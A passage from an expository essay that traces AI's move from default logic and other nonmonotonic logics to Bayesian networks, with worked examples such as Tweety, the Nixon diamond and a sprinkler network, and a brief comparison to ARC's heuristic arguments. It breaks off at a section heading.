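# From default logic to Bayesian networks, and what the shift suggests about heuristic arguments

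## The problem of drawing conclusions that may have to be withdrawn

Defeasible reasoning draws conclusions that further information may overturn. People reason this way all the time, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long wanted programs to do it too. By the 1980s they had two formal accounts of how to do this. One was nonmonotonic logic, a family of logics that allow default rules. The other was probability theory, computed over a kind of graph that the computer scientist Judea Pearl named the Bayesian network. By the mid-1990s Bayesian networks had become the leading framework for reasoning under uncertainty. A version of the same problem came up again in 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a search for a formal theory of "heuristic arguments", which support an estimate about a computation without proving it.

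In the standard example of the problem, a program's knowledge base contains the statements that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird. The program should conclude that Tweety flies. If someone then adds that Tweety is a penguin, the program should withdraw that conclusion. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* also gives a version with a kiwi.) Both original statements are still true, and the conclusion was reasonable until the third was added.

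### Why classical logic cannot take a conclusion back

In classical logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Adding a premise can only rule out some of those situations, and the conclusion is still true in the rest. So if a set of premises Γ implies C, then Γ together with any further premises A also implies C. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Darwiche's *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* explains it in terms of proofs, noting that a proof remains valid when premises are added to the ones it uses. A consequence relation is nonmonotonic if adding a premise can remove a conclusion, as the Tweety example requires.

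Wording the rule more carefully does not avoid this problem. With the rule "all birds fly", the program reaches the right conclusion about Tweety but derives a contradiction about the penguin, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The rule "normal birds fly" avoids the contradiction, but the program cannot conclude that Tweety flies without the further information that Tweety is normal. The rule could instead list its exceptions, so that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not dead, and so on. But that list has no end, and the program would have to rule out every exception before it could conclude that a bird flies.

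In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two of the founders of the logical approach to AI, ran into the endless list in a more mundane case. They wanted to derive that someone who looks up a person's number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation with that person. They wrote down seven things that could go wrong, including a torn-out page, a blind caller, an inked-over entry and a phone system that was out of order. One could always add more, a difficulty AI researchers came to call the qualification problem.

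Programmers met this problem before logicians had a theory of it. In *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Sandewall (2008) recalls building a system in 1967 with an operator named "unless", meant for exceptional circumstances that one can usually ignore, such as the ceiling falling down. The system assumed the exception was absent if no reason for it was recorded, and it kept a list of what each belief depended on so that it could retract the belief if that support was lost. Other programs of the following decade also drew conclusions from missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheduler that puts a meeting on Wednesday if nothing favors another day, and a flight database that answers "no" to a question about direct flights from Detroit to Bologna because it contains no such flight.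 Both use the absence of information as a premise, so more information can overturn the result.

In the dispute of roughly 1970 to 1975 that Sandewall describes, Marvin Minsky and Carl Hewitt of MIT argued against using logic in AI, partly because common sense relies on defaults, which a monotonic logic cannot express. Minsky was still criticizing logic in 1982. According to McCarthy's draft *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), he gave a presidential address citing ostriches and dead birds as exceptions that no logic would handle well, not even a nonmonotonic one. Logicians had meanwhile accepted part of the criticism and begun building nonmonotonic logics. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), the report that introduced default logic, treats a default conclusion as a belief that may be modified or rejected in light of later observations.

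Probability theory is an obvious alternative. "Birds usually fly" sounds like a statement about how many birds fly, and mathematicians had been using probability to handle such statements for centuries. Some defaults may not be of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone making a plan may reasonably ignore a possibility that is not improbable, if planning for it has no practical use. But for birds, diseases and faulty machines, the probabilistic reading is natural enough that its absence from early AI needs explaining.

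### Why AI did not begin with probability

In the same 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence in the program. First, it was unclear how to assign a number to a sentence containing "all" or "some" so that the number matched the conviction people actually have. Second, the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily available. Most people know that a telephone call normally goes through, for example, but hardly anyone could say how probable it is that the right page is missing from the telephone book. They called a formalism that required such numbers "epistemologically inadequate" because it could not express the knowledge that people really have. They tentatively suggested an operator, "normally", that would let the program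 infer that something was probably so, without attaching a number, as long as nothing the program held contradicted it.

Darwiche gives several more reasons for the early suspicion of probability. Researchers at the time valued formalisms that resembled human thinking, and doubted that people think in numbers. They got the knowledge for their programs by interviewing experts, who reportedly disliked giving numbers. If changing a 0.90 to a 0.95 altered the program's answer, the answer looked fragile, and if it didn't, the precision seemed unnecessary. Some programs did use numbers, including the medical expert system MYCIN, but MYCIN combined them with its own formulas.

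The computational objection to using probability seemed the most decisive. A joint probability distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of the variables in a problem. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Probable Probabilities*, credits Gilbert Harman with observing in 1986 how quickly the number becomes unmanageable: 300 simple propositions, far too few for many real problems, require 2^300 probabilities, or about 10^90. A medical program might need hundreds of variables for symptoms, diseases and patient histories. AI researchers commonly believed that a probabilistic program would have to store all of these probabilities, so they rejected the approach as impractical.

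The belief was mistaken, and the reason is conditional independence. McCarthy and Hayes's complaint about where the numbers come from was harder to address, and Darwiche says that Pearl's work in the 1980s left it largely unanswered.

### Probability and conditional independence in one example

Suppose a zoo keeps 1,000 birds and records whether each one is a penguin, whether it flies and whether it eats fish.

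| | Flies, eats fish | Flies, eats no fish | Does not fly, eats fish | Does not fly, eats no fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins (100) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Other birds (900) | 81 | 729 | 9 | 81 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 turns the table into a joint distribution over three variables. The "flies" cells add up to 810 out of 1,000, so the probability that a randomly chosen bird flies is 0.81.

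The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A within the cases where B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Of the 190 birds that eat fish, 81 fly, so P(flies | eats fish) = 81/190, or about 0.43. None of the penguins fly. For someone who learns about Tweety one fact at a time, the probability that Tweety flies therefore starts at 0.81, drops to 0.43 on hearing that Tweety eats fish, and drops to 0 on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. If they had heard instead that Tweety is *not* a penguin, it would have risen from 0.43 to 81/90, or 0.9. Conditional probabilities ordinarily rise and fall like this, and Pearl emphasized the fact in arguing his case, because logicians needed special machinery to get behaviour that the probability calculus already had. The register of birds stays the same throughout, and the probability changes because the set of birds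 under consideration changes.

Now look only at the 900 birds that are not penguins. Of these, 810 fly, a proportion of 0.9. Of the 90 among them that eat fish, 81 fly, which is again 0.9. Once it is settled that a bird is not a penguin, its diet has no bearing on whether it flies. The same holds among the penguins, none of which fly whatever they eat. Diet mattered before only because it was a clue to the species. Flying and diet are, in the standard term, conditionally independent given species. In general X is conditionally independent of Y given Z if

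P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z)

for all values of the three that can occur together. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, writes this as X ⊥⊥ Y | Z, a notation due to the statistician A. P. Dawid.

This independence reduces how many numbers we need to fill in the table. The eight cells add up to 1, so without the independence we would need seven numbers. With it, five are enough: the proportion of penguins, the proportion of fliers in each of the two groups, and the proportion of fish-eaters in each. The reduction is trivial here, but it grows with the number of traits. With species and 299 other yes-or-no traits, each depending on species alone, 599 numbers replace Harman's 10^90. Few real domains are that simple, and the size of the reduction depends on which independences hold.

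The probabilities in the zoo example are frequencies, which anyone can check by counting. In most AI applications, probabilities are degrees of belief, and Pearl adopts that reading in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*. Darwiche remarks that the methods do not depend on which reading is chosen, since the same laws govern both.

A program can act directly on a default conclusion such as "it flies", but with a degree of belief it still has to work out what to do. Darwiche imagines trying to catch a bird worth $40. One method costs $30 and always works. Another costs $10, always catches a bird that cannot fly, and catches a flying one a quarter of the time. If the bird flies with probability p, the program has to compare a certain gain of $10 with an expected gain of 30 − 30p dollars, and should choose the $30 method when p is above two thirds. That method is therefore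 better at 0.81, and the $10 method is better at 0.43. Using probabilities thus requires a theory of decision as well, but it lets the program take account of the stakes.

### From 1969 to the mid-1990s

- **1969.** McCarthy and Hayes publish "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence".
- **1974.** Minsky publishes his paper on frames, in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "monotonicity" apparently makes its first appearance in print.
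- **1979.** Jon Doyle describes a "truth maintenance system", and Reiter circulates his report on default logic.
- **1980.** The journal *Artificial Intelligence* brings out a special issue on nonmonotonic reasoning. Papers by McCarthy, by Reiter, and by Drew McDermott and Doyle appear that year, each with a different formalism.
- **1982–83.** Pearl, then Jin Kim and Pearl, publish the first algorithms for updating probabilities across a network.
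- **1985.** Pearl coins the term "Bayesian network".
- **1988.** Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* appears, as does Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter's algorithm for networks of any shape.
- **1990.** Gregory Cooper publishes a result on how hard such computations are in the worst case.
- **1991.** David Heckerman publishes work on networks for medical diagnosis.
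- **1993–94.** Peter Spirtes and colleagues publish on finding causal structure in data, and Heckerman and colleagues on learning networks from data.

The two lines of research overlapped for most of the 1980s. According to van der Gaag and Renooij's *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (2025), Bayesian networks were introduced in the late 1980s and quickly became popular.

### Heuristic arguments, and the steps of the comparison

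*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a heuristic argument as one that supports an estimate much as a proof supports a theorem, except that a further argument can overturn it. Its main ingredient is the default guess that, if nothing is known about how two quantities relate, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Number theorists reason this way when they treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated events in order to guess how many such pairs there are. The same guess goes badly wrong for x and x + 1, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Noticing this overturns the guess, just as learning that Tweety is a penguin overturns the conclusion that Tweety flies. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, all then at ARC, wanted a program that would take in such arguments and return a best guess (a "heuristic estimator"),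 and knew of none that met their conditions. ARC hopes to use explanations of this general kind to predict when a neural network will misbehave, though its executive director, in *Returning to ARC*, puts the chance that good explanations are tractable to find at less than even. The position is a little like that of AI in the 1970s, with defaults that work well informally and no settled formalism for them. The older episode is an interesting possible precedent because the default guess looks like a default rule in its form and like a statement of probability in its content. But the precedent may mislead, because whether Tweety flies is a fact about the world, while the definition of a computation already fixes the quantity that ARC wants to estimate.

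Anyone who builds a reasoner of any of these three kinds has the same jobs to do, and the methods can differ at each:

1. **State the knowledge.** Somebody has to write down that birds usually fly, in a form that a program can use and a person can get right.
2. **Revise.** When the news about the penguin arrives, the right conclusions have to go and the others have to stay.
3. **Ignore what is irrelevant.** News that Tweety is yellow should change nothing, and the program should not need a separate instruction for every such fact.
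4. **Compute.** The answer has to arrive in a reasonable time, including on problems with hundreds of variables.
5. **Check.** If the method needs numbers, they have to come from somewhere, and somebody has to find out whether the program's answers are any good.

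## Stating knowledge as default rules

In default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, "birds usually fly" is a rule of inference. The ordinary facts in the knowledge base are sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and named individuals. A default rule permits a step from those facts that first-order logic would not allow. It has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, in that order:

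bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

In words, if x is a bird according to the program's beliefs, and "x flies" is consistent with those beliefs, then the program may conclude that x flies. The x is a placeholder, so the rule covers Tweety, Polly and any bird mentioned later. A rule can also have no prerequisite, or several justifications, each of which must be consistent with the beliefs. A default theory consists of a set D of such rules and a set W of facts.

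The bird rule has the same sentence as its justification and its conclusion, and Reiter called rules of this kind normal. In a semi-normal rule the justification contains the conclusion and something more:

bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The program can use this rule as long as none of its beliefs contradict the assumption that Tweety is not a penguin. This is the advantage over a list of exceptions in classical logic, where the program would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin.

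Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, limit default rules to what is typical of a kind. Knowing that most voters prefer Carter doesn't justify assuming that Maureen, a voter, prefers him, because "most" there only means a majority. "Most birds fly" also describes what a normal bird is like, so it does support assuming that Polly, a bird, flies. Their test is to replace "most" with "typically", which sounds right in the sentence about birds but wrong in the one about voters.

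### What counts as an extension

The phrase "consistent with those beliefs" is circular, because the program's beliefs depend on which rules it applies, and which rules it may apply depends on its beliefs. A conclusion that seemed safe early on may contradict a later one. Reiter therefore tested each justification against the finished set of beliefs. One guesses the finished set, works out what the rules would yield if the guess were right, and checks whether the result matches the guess.

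Marek and Nerode, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, state this with an operator Γ. For a guess T, Γ(T) is the smallest set S that meets three conditions:

1. S contains every fact in W.
2. S contains everything that follows from its own members in classical logic.
3. For every rule α : β / γ, if S contains α, and ¬β does not follow from T, then S contains γ.

A set E is an extension if Γ(E) = E. This means that every belief in E can be derived from the facts and the rules that E allows, and that E contains everything that follows from them. The third condition requires the prerequisite to be in S, so the program must have derived it, but the justification only has to be consistent with the guess.

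For Tweety, let W contain three facts: Tweety is a bird, all penguins are birds, and no penguin flies. D contains only the normal bird rule. The only thing this rule can add about Tweety is "Tweety flies", so there are two guesses to try. The table shows the result of trying each one before and after adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin.

| Facts | Guess T | Does "Tweety does not fly" follow from T? | Γ(T) | Extension? |
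|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird | The facts alone | No | The facts and "Tweety flies" | No |
| Tweety is a bird | The facts and "Tweety flies" | No | The facts and "Tweety flies" | Yes |
| Tweety is also a penguin | The facts alone | Yes | The facts alone | Yes |
| Tweety is also a penguin | The facts and "Tweety flies" | Yes, since T is contradictory | The facts alone | No |

(Each set also includes its classical consequences.)

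The University of Groningen's *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* gives an equivalent definition that builds the extension in stages. Stage E₀ is the set of facts. Each later stage contains the classical consequences of the previous stage, plus the conclusion of every rule whose prerequisite is in the previous stage and whose justification is consistent with the final E. Before Tweety is known to be a penguin, E₀ contains "Tweety is a bird", so the rule puts "Tweety flies" into E₁. Since no penguin flies, E₂ contains "Tweety is not a penguin". The construction stops there because nothing further follows.

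Once W includes the fact that Tweety is a penguin, E₁ contains "Tweety does not fly" by classical logic alone. The bird rule's prerequisite still holds, but its justification now contradicts E, so the rule adds nothing. "Tweety flies" and "Tweety is not a penguin" are no longer conclusions, but "Tweety is a bird" still is. The rule is unchanged and still applies to Polly.

### Two extensions, or none

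Tweety's theory has exactly one extension each time, but default logic does not guarantee this. Consider two normal rules:

quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

Suppose we have two default rules, that Quakers are normally pacifists and that Republicans normally are not. Morgenstern, in *Nonmonotonic Logics*, applies them to Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If we guess that Nixon is a pacifist, the guess blocks the Republican rule, and the Quaker rule then leads to the conclusion we guessed. If we guess that he is not a pacifist, the guess blocks the Quaker rule, and the Republican rule leads to the conclusion we guessed. So there are two extensions, and nothing in the theory favors either. The example is called the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its usual diagram.

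Having two extensions is arguably reasonable here, because there is a case for each answer. In other examples, one of the extensions is plainly wrong. The best known is the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987. Someone loads a gun at 1:00 and fires it at a turkey at 3:00, and the default rules are that guns stay loaded and turkeys stay alive. In one extension the gun stays loaded and the turkey dies, but in the other the gun comes unloaded for no reason before 3:00 and the turkey lives.

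A theory may also have no extension. One example has no facts and the single rule "if not-a is consistent, conclude a", written : ¬a / a. If we guess an extension without a, not-a is consistent with it, so the rule applies and adds a. If we guess one that includes a, not-a is inconsistent with it, so the rule does not apply and nothing supports a. Neither guess matches the conclusions derived from it, as an extension must.

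Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but sensible-looking rules can have the same effect in combination. Suppose three people might come to a party. Ann will come unless Bob does, Bob will come unless Carol does, and Carol will come unless Ann does. As semi-normal rules:

: ann ∧ ¬bob / ann

: bob ∧ ¬carol / bob

: carol ∧ ¬ann / carol

If Ann comes, Carol's rule does not apply, so Carol stays at home. Then Bob's rule does apply, so Bob comes, which removes the only reason to think Ann would come. The same argument works starting from Bob or Carol. If nobody comes, all three rules apply. The theory therefore has no extension, although any two of the rules on their own would have one.

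Normal rules cannot fail in this way. Reiter proved that every theory containing only normal rules has an extension. He also proved that adding more normal rules can enlarge an existing extension but never requires giving up any of it, a property called semi-monotonicity. He claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. Within the year, he and Criscuolo conceded that this seemed true only if one ignored how the rules interact.

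### A hundred parts that each probably work

Default logic can also go wrong when there is exactly one extension and no conflict between rules. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each of which works with probability 0.99, independently of the others. An engineer writes the rule

part(x) : works(x) / works(x)

which is right about 99 parts in every 100. No fact contradicts any of its instances, so the single extension contains "part 1 works", "part 2 works" and so on up to part 100. Because an extension contains the classical consequences of its members, it also contains "all 100 parts work". The probability of that is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The program has concluded something that is more likely false than true, by a series of steps each of which was very safe.

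A default conclusion, once drawn, has the same standing as a fact. The extension does not record that each step carried a one per cent risk, so there is no way to add up the risks. This is a problem even if default rules were never meant for statistics. A normal part does work, so "parts typically work" passes Reiter and Criscuolo's test.

The example is similar to the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, but one ticket will win, so these beliefs cannot all be true. The same contradiction arises with the machine if we add the fact that at least one part is broken. The theory now has 100 extensions, each with a different broken part and 99 working ones. If the program accepts only what all the extensions share, it can no longer conclude that any particular part works. Yet the probability that a given part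 works has fallen only from 0.99 to about 0.984.

Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, proves that no default system can have all of these properties:

- If "birds fly" is a default and all the program has been told about Tweety is that it is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies.
- If it concludes A and concludes B, it concludes "A and B".
- It accepts "either A or B" as a fact, and any defaults that do not directly conflict.
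- It never concludes anything it has been told is false.

The proof has the same form as the lottery paradox. Suppose there are n defaults about birds and a fact that no bird satisfies all of them. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program draws each of the n conclusions and combines them, which contradicts the fact. According to Poole, systems that require all extensions to agree no longer draw the simple conclusion about Tweety. Many probabilistic systems instead give up combining conclusions.

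Poole thinks the situation is normal in a large knowledge base, because people divide birds into kinds precisely when each kind is unusual in some way. Emus and penguins don't fly, hummingbirds are tiny, and sandpipers nest on the ground. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, is of ordinary size and nests in a tree, and so will rule out each of these kinds. If every listed kind except the canary is unusual, it concludes that Tweety is a canary. If somebody then adds that canaries are unusually bright in color, no kind is left, and a program that requires all extensions to agree can no longer conclude even that Tweety flies.

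The conclusion about the machine would be correct if a default were a convention between the program and the person supplying the facts, an idea Poole considers. Under this convention, anyone who mentions a bird that cannot fly must say that it cannot, so an engineer who lists 100 parts and reports no fault has vouched for every part. If there are several extensions, somebody has broken the convention and should correct the knowledge base. This reading is coherent, but it requires an informant who knows about every exception, and an engineer looking for a fault does not yet know where the faults are.

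### Repairs for conflicting rules

When default rules produce several extensions, one response is to keep the rules and decide how to interpret the result. On the credulous reading (Poole calls it "brave"), the program may accept anything in at least one extension. On the sceptical reading, it accepts only what is in all of them. For Nixon, the sceptical program concludes neither that he is a pacifist nor that he isn't, which seems right. The credulous program can derive either conclusion, so it needs some way to stay within one extension to avoid asserting both.

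The sceptical reading is too cautious when one rule is an exception to another. In *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, Poole (1990) gives an example in which all emus are birds, birds fly by default, and emus by default do not. Every emu meets the prerequisites of both defaults and so produces two extensions, which means a sceptical program can never use the emu rule.

The obvious answer is to give the emu rule priority. Either whoever writes the rules ranks them, or the system works out which is more specific, an approach Poole formalized in *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985). The emu rule takes priority because all emus are birds but not all birds are emus. Programs that stored knowledge as a network of linked concepts already used a crude version of this, choosing the conclusion at the end of the shortest path. Reiter and Criscuolo show how the shortest-path method fails. Suppose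 Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically hawks, and no hawk is a pacifist. The path from a Quaker Republican to "pacifist" is one link shorter than the path to "not a pacifist", so the program concludes that he is a pacifist, only because somebody put "hawk" between "Republican" and "not a pacifist".

A fixed ranking also has problems, which Poole illustrates with a chain of rules about Quebec. By default, Canadians are native English speakers, but Quebecois are not. By default, people in Quebec are Quebecois, people who say they are "en Quebec" are in Quebec, and if Fred reports that someone said this, they said it. The later rules are useful only if each outranks the rule about Canadians speaking English. Now suppose Mary is a Canadian who is in Quebec but is not Quebecois. Fred reports that she said she was "en Quebec", which she would not have said if she were a native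 English speaker. The ranking makes the program accept Fred's report and conclude that English is not her native language. But the ranking came from other cases and doesn't show whether Fred is more reliable than a generalization about Canadians.

Reiter and Criscuolo's own repair was to write the exceptions into the rules. For Quakers and Republicans, this gives

quaker(x) : pacifist(x) ∧ ¬republican(x) / pacifist(x)

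republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) ∧ ¬quaker(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

The rules still work for ordinary Quakers and ordinary Republicans. Neither rule applies to Nixon, so there is one extension, and it contains neither the claim that he is a pacifist nor the claim that he isn't.

The cost is that the Quaker rule now mentions Republicans. Whoever writes it has to know that a rule about Republicans exists and that it has the opposite conclusion. The rule "adults are typically employed" shows how this grows. University students are typically adults and typically not employed, so the rule needs an exception for students. High school dropouts are typically adults too. Nobody has said whether they are typically employed, but with normal rules the program would go from "dropout" to "adult" to "employed", so the rule needs another exception to stop it:

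adult(x) : employed(x) ∧ ¬student(x) ∧ ¬dropout(x) / employed(x)

The exceptions are there because of other rules in the knowledge base and have little to do with what the author knew about adults and work. Adding a rule about retired people would mean revising this one again. Facts without exceptions do not force such revisions. In the Tweety example, the plain bird rule did not need to mention penguins, because "no penguin flies" was enough to block it.

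Reiter and Criscuolo saw this as a loss compared with first-order logic. If a set of axioms is true of some world, it stays true when we add another truth about that world. But adding a default rule that is correct by itself may produce unwarranted conclusions in combination with the others. They proposed software that would search the knowledge base for rules with opposite conclusions, try to prove that no individual could meet both prerequisites, and, if it couldn't, ask the author what to conclude about such an individual. A base of 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs, and although most would be harmless, a person or program has to establish that.

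Semi-normal rules lack the guarantees of normal ones, as the party example showed, and they also mishandle "either/or" information. In Poole's example, a person's left arm is usable by default unless it is broken, and the same goes for the right. We remember that Matt had a broken arm but not which one. The known facts don't rule out that the left arm is unbroken, so the program concludes that it is usable, and it does the same for the right. It therefore concludes that both arms are usable even though it also holds that one is broken, which Poole calls "definitely a bug". The program tests the assumption "not broken" when it uses each rule but never adds it to its conclusions, so it never checks the two assumptions against each other.

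If we use normal rules instead, with "a broken arm is not usable" as a fact, we get two extensions with one usable arm in each, which is much better. But sometimes we want the semi-normal behaviour. Suppose anyone who has a motive and might be guilty is a suspect. If Pete and Mary both have motives and we know that one of them is innocent, they should both be suspects. So the right form for an exception depends on what the rule is about, and whoever writes the rule has to choose it case by case.

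### Circumscription and autoepistemic logic

John McCarthy's circumscription avoids special rules of inference. A default is written as an ordinary sentence with an escape clause, such as "every bird that is not abnormal flies", and conclusions are drawn on the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. McCarthy's draft *Circumscription* (1979) describes the general idea as jumping to the conclusion that the objects one can show to have a property are the only ones that have it. Suppose Tweety is a bird, Opus is a penguin, and penguins are abnormal birds. Opus must be abnormal, but nothing forces Tweety to be, so Tweety flies. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model, meaning every situation in which all the facts hold and the set of abnormal things is as small as possible. Nixon must be abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican, and there are minimal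 models of both kinds, so circumscription leaves the question open. It is therefore sceptical by definition. The canary problem affects it too, since there will be a minimal model in which flight is the respect in which Tweety is unusual.

Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, from 1985, is about what a reasoner can infer from its own lack of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates the idea with someone who concludes that he has no sister because he would know if he had one. The logic adds an operator L, meaning "I believe that", so that the bird rule becomes an ordinary sentence:

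L bird(x) ∧ ¬L ¬flies(x) → flies(x)

Moore's version of the rule is the sentence "If I believe that x is a bird and do not believe that x can't fly, then x flies." The counterpart of an extension is a "stable expansion", a set of beliefs that is also correct about itself. It contains "I believe P" for every P in the set and "I do not believe P" for every P outside it. As in default logic, there may be several such sets or none. Reiter's rule permits a guess about birds, whereas Moore's sentence amounts to the claim that I would have heard about any bird that couldn't fly.

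### What default rules make easy

Default rules meet McCarthy and Hayes's demand for a formalism that can express what people know. Anyone can write the bird rule in one line without knowing what fraction of birds fly, and an expert can write rules about patients or machines in the same way. The example of the 100 parts shows the drawback of leaving out the numbers, but the drawback may be small when a chain of reasoning is short and its exceptions are rare.

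A few rules can also replace many facts. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes a small scene of blocks on a table, with five facts recording which object rests on which. To answer questions about the scene, a first-order program also needs eight facts about which blocks do not support which, along with general laws such as "nothing supports itself". With the closed-world default, "if you cannot deduce that P, conclude that not P", the program can answer questions without any of this negative information. The default is safe only if the positive list is complete, and the program still needs the general laws to detect a mistaken update. Similarly, a first-order program would need a separate axiom for each action that does not move a box, such as painting it, switching on a light or speaking. The default that things stay as they are unless the program can deduce otherwise replaces all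 these axioms, although the turkey example shows that this presumption needs care.

Finally, default rules have the whole of first-order logic available to them. Reiter and Criscuolo write "American adults typically own a car" as

american(x) ∧ adult(x) : ∃y (car(y) ∧ owns(x, y)) / ∃y (car(y) ∧ owns(x, y))

where ∃y means "there is some y such that". The rule applies to people the author has never heard of, and it lets the program conclude that each of them has a car without saying which one. The author does not have to list the people or the cars in advance. In full first-order logic, however, no algorithm can always decide whether a justification is consistent, so a working program has to restrict the language or settle for an approximate test.

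## Stating knowledge as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network specifies which features of a domain depend directly on which others, and how strongly. The program derives its conclusions from that description by the laws of probability, without the rules a default theory uses to permit particular reasoning steps. In a short statement on the website Edge, Pearl describes the move away from rule-based systems as a decision to model the disease or the oil field itself, instead of the steps of reasoning about it.

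A network of three variables can describe the zoo's birds, with one arrow from "penguin" to "flies" and another from "penguin" to "eats fish". The table for "penguin" gives the probability that a bird is a penguin, 0.1. The table for "flies" has a row for the default, 0.9 for birds other than penguins, and a row for the exception, 0 for penguins. The table for "eats fish" gives 1 for penguins and 0.1 for other birds. "Birds usually fly" follows from these tables and isn't stated separately, since the probability that a bird flies is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

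### Building the graph

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, gives a procedure for building such a network:

1. Choose the variables and the values each can take.
2. Put them in an order, preferably with causes before effects.
3. Take the variables one at a time. For each, find the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the rest, meaning that once we know their values, the other earlier variables make no difference to it. These are its parents. Draw an arrow from each parent to the variable.
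4. Give each variable a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

Every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one, so the graph cannot contain a cycle.

A small example in Pearl's 2014 survey has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. The season comes first and has no parents. Rain and the sprinkler both depend on the season. If the sprinkler runs on a timer that somebody resets every few months, then once we know the season, knowing whether it rains doesn't help us predict whether the sprinkler is on, so there is no arrow from rain to the sprinkler. Either rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement, and the season affects the pavement only through them. Whether the pavement is slippery depends only on whether it is wet.

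| Variable | Parents | Numbers in its table |
|---|---|---|
| Season (four values) | None | 3 |
| Rain | Season | 4 |
| Sprinkler | Season | 4 |
| Wet | Rain, sprinkler | 4 |
| Slippery | Wet | 2 |

The season's distribution takes only three numbers to specify because its four probabilities sum to 1. The whole network takes 17, and a full joint distribution over the same variables takes 63.

The order in step 2 can be arbitrary, but a bad order hides the structure. Pearl's example is a set of coins and a detector that goes off if any coin lands heads. If ten coins come first and the detector last, the graph has ten arrows, one from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, every coin depends on the detector and on all the coins before it. For example, if the detector has gone off and the first nine coins are tails, the tenth must be heads. This graph has 55 arrows, the most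 that 11 variables allow. Both graphs can represent the same distribution, but only the first shows that the coins are independent. Pearl thinks people agree about what influences what because they all put causes first.

Step 1 takes more care than it may seem to. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 1987) describes building a network of about 30 variables with a plant pathologist who advised orchard owners on root disorders in apple trees. Drawing the first version of the graph took about a day. Henrion and the pathologist then had to define each value, because nobody can judge the probability of "damage" without knowing what counts as damage. They defined "temporary damage" as a 25 per cent loss of fruit this year, and "permanent damage" as a 60 per cent loss this year and a 15 per cent loss in every later year.

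### Why the small tables are enough

The definition of conditional probability implies that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying this repeatedly to n variables gives the chain rule, which holds for any distribution and any order:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × ... × P(xn | x1, ..., xn−1)

The chain rule alone saves nothing, because the last factor needs a number for every combination of all the other variables. But whoever built the graph declared at step 3 that

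P(xi | x1, ..., xi−1) = P(xi | parents of xi)

for every variable. Substituting this into each factor gives the factorisation that defines a Bayesian network:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product over i of P(xi | parents of xi)

For the pavement, the right-hand side is P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). Suppose the tables give summer a probability of 0.25 and, in summer, give no rain 0.9 and the sprinkler being on 0.6. Suppose they also give a wet pavement 0.9 when only the sprinkler is on, and a slippery pavement 0.8 when it is wet. The probability of a rainless summer day with the sprinkler on and the pavement wet and slippery is then 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.097. The program can compute any of the 64 entries in the joint distribution this way without storing them.

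The derivation also works in reverse. Whoever fills in the tables can choose any numbers, as long as none is negative and each row adds up to 1. Their product is always a joint distribution, and its conditional probabilities are the ones in the tables. Other ways of asking for probabilities lack this guarantee. Pearl considers an expert who gives probabilities for each pair of three variables, which will normally lead to a contradiction. Suppose the expert thinks that the two variables in each pair differ 90 per cent of the time, and that all three are yes-or-no variables. Each judgement is possible on its own, but the three together are not. At most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so the probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.7. Asking about only two of the pairs avoids the contradiction but leaves some questions unanswered.

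Default rules have no such guarantee either. The rules about Ann, Bob and Carol failed because they formed a circle, and the ordering in step 2 prevents circles.

### How far this answers the old objections

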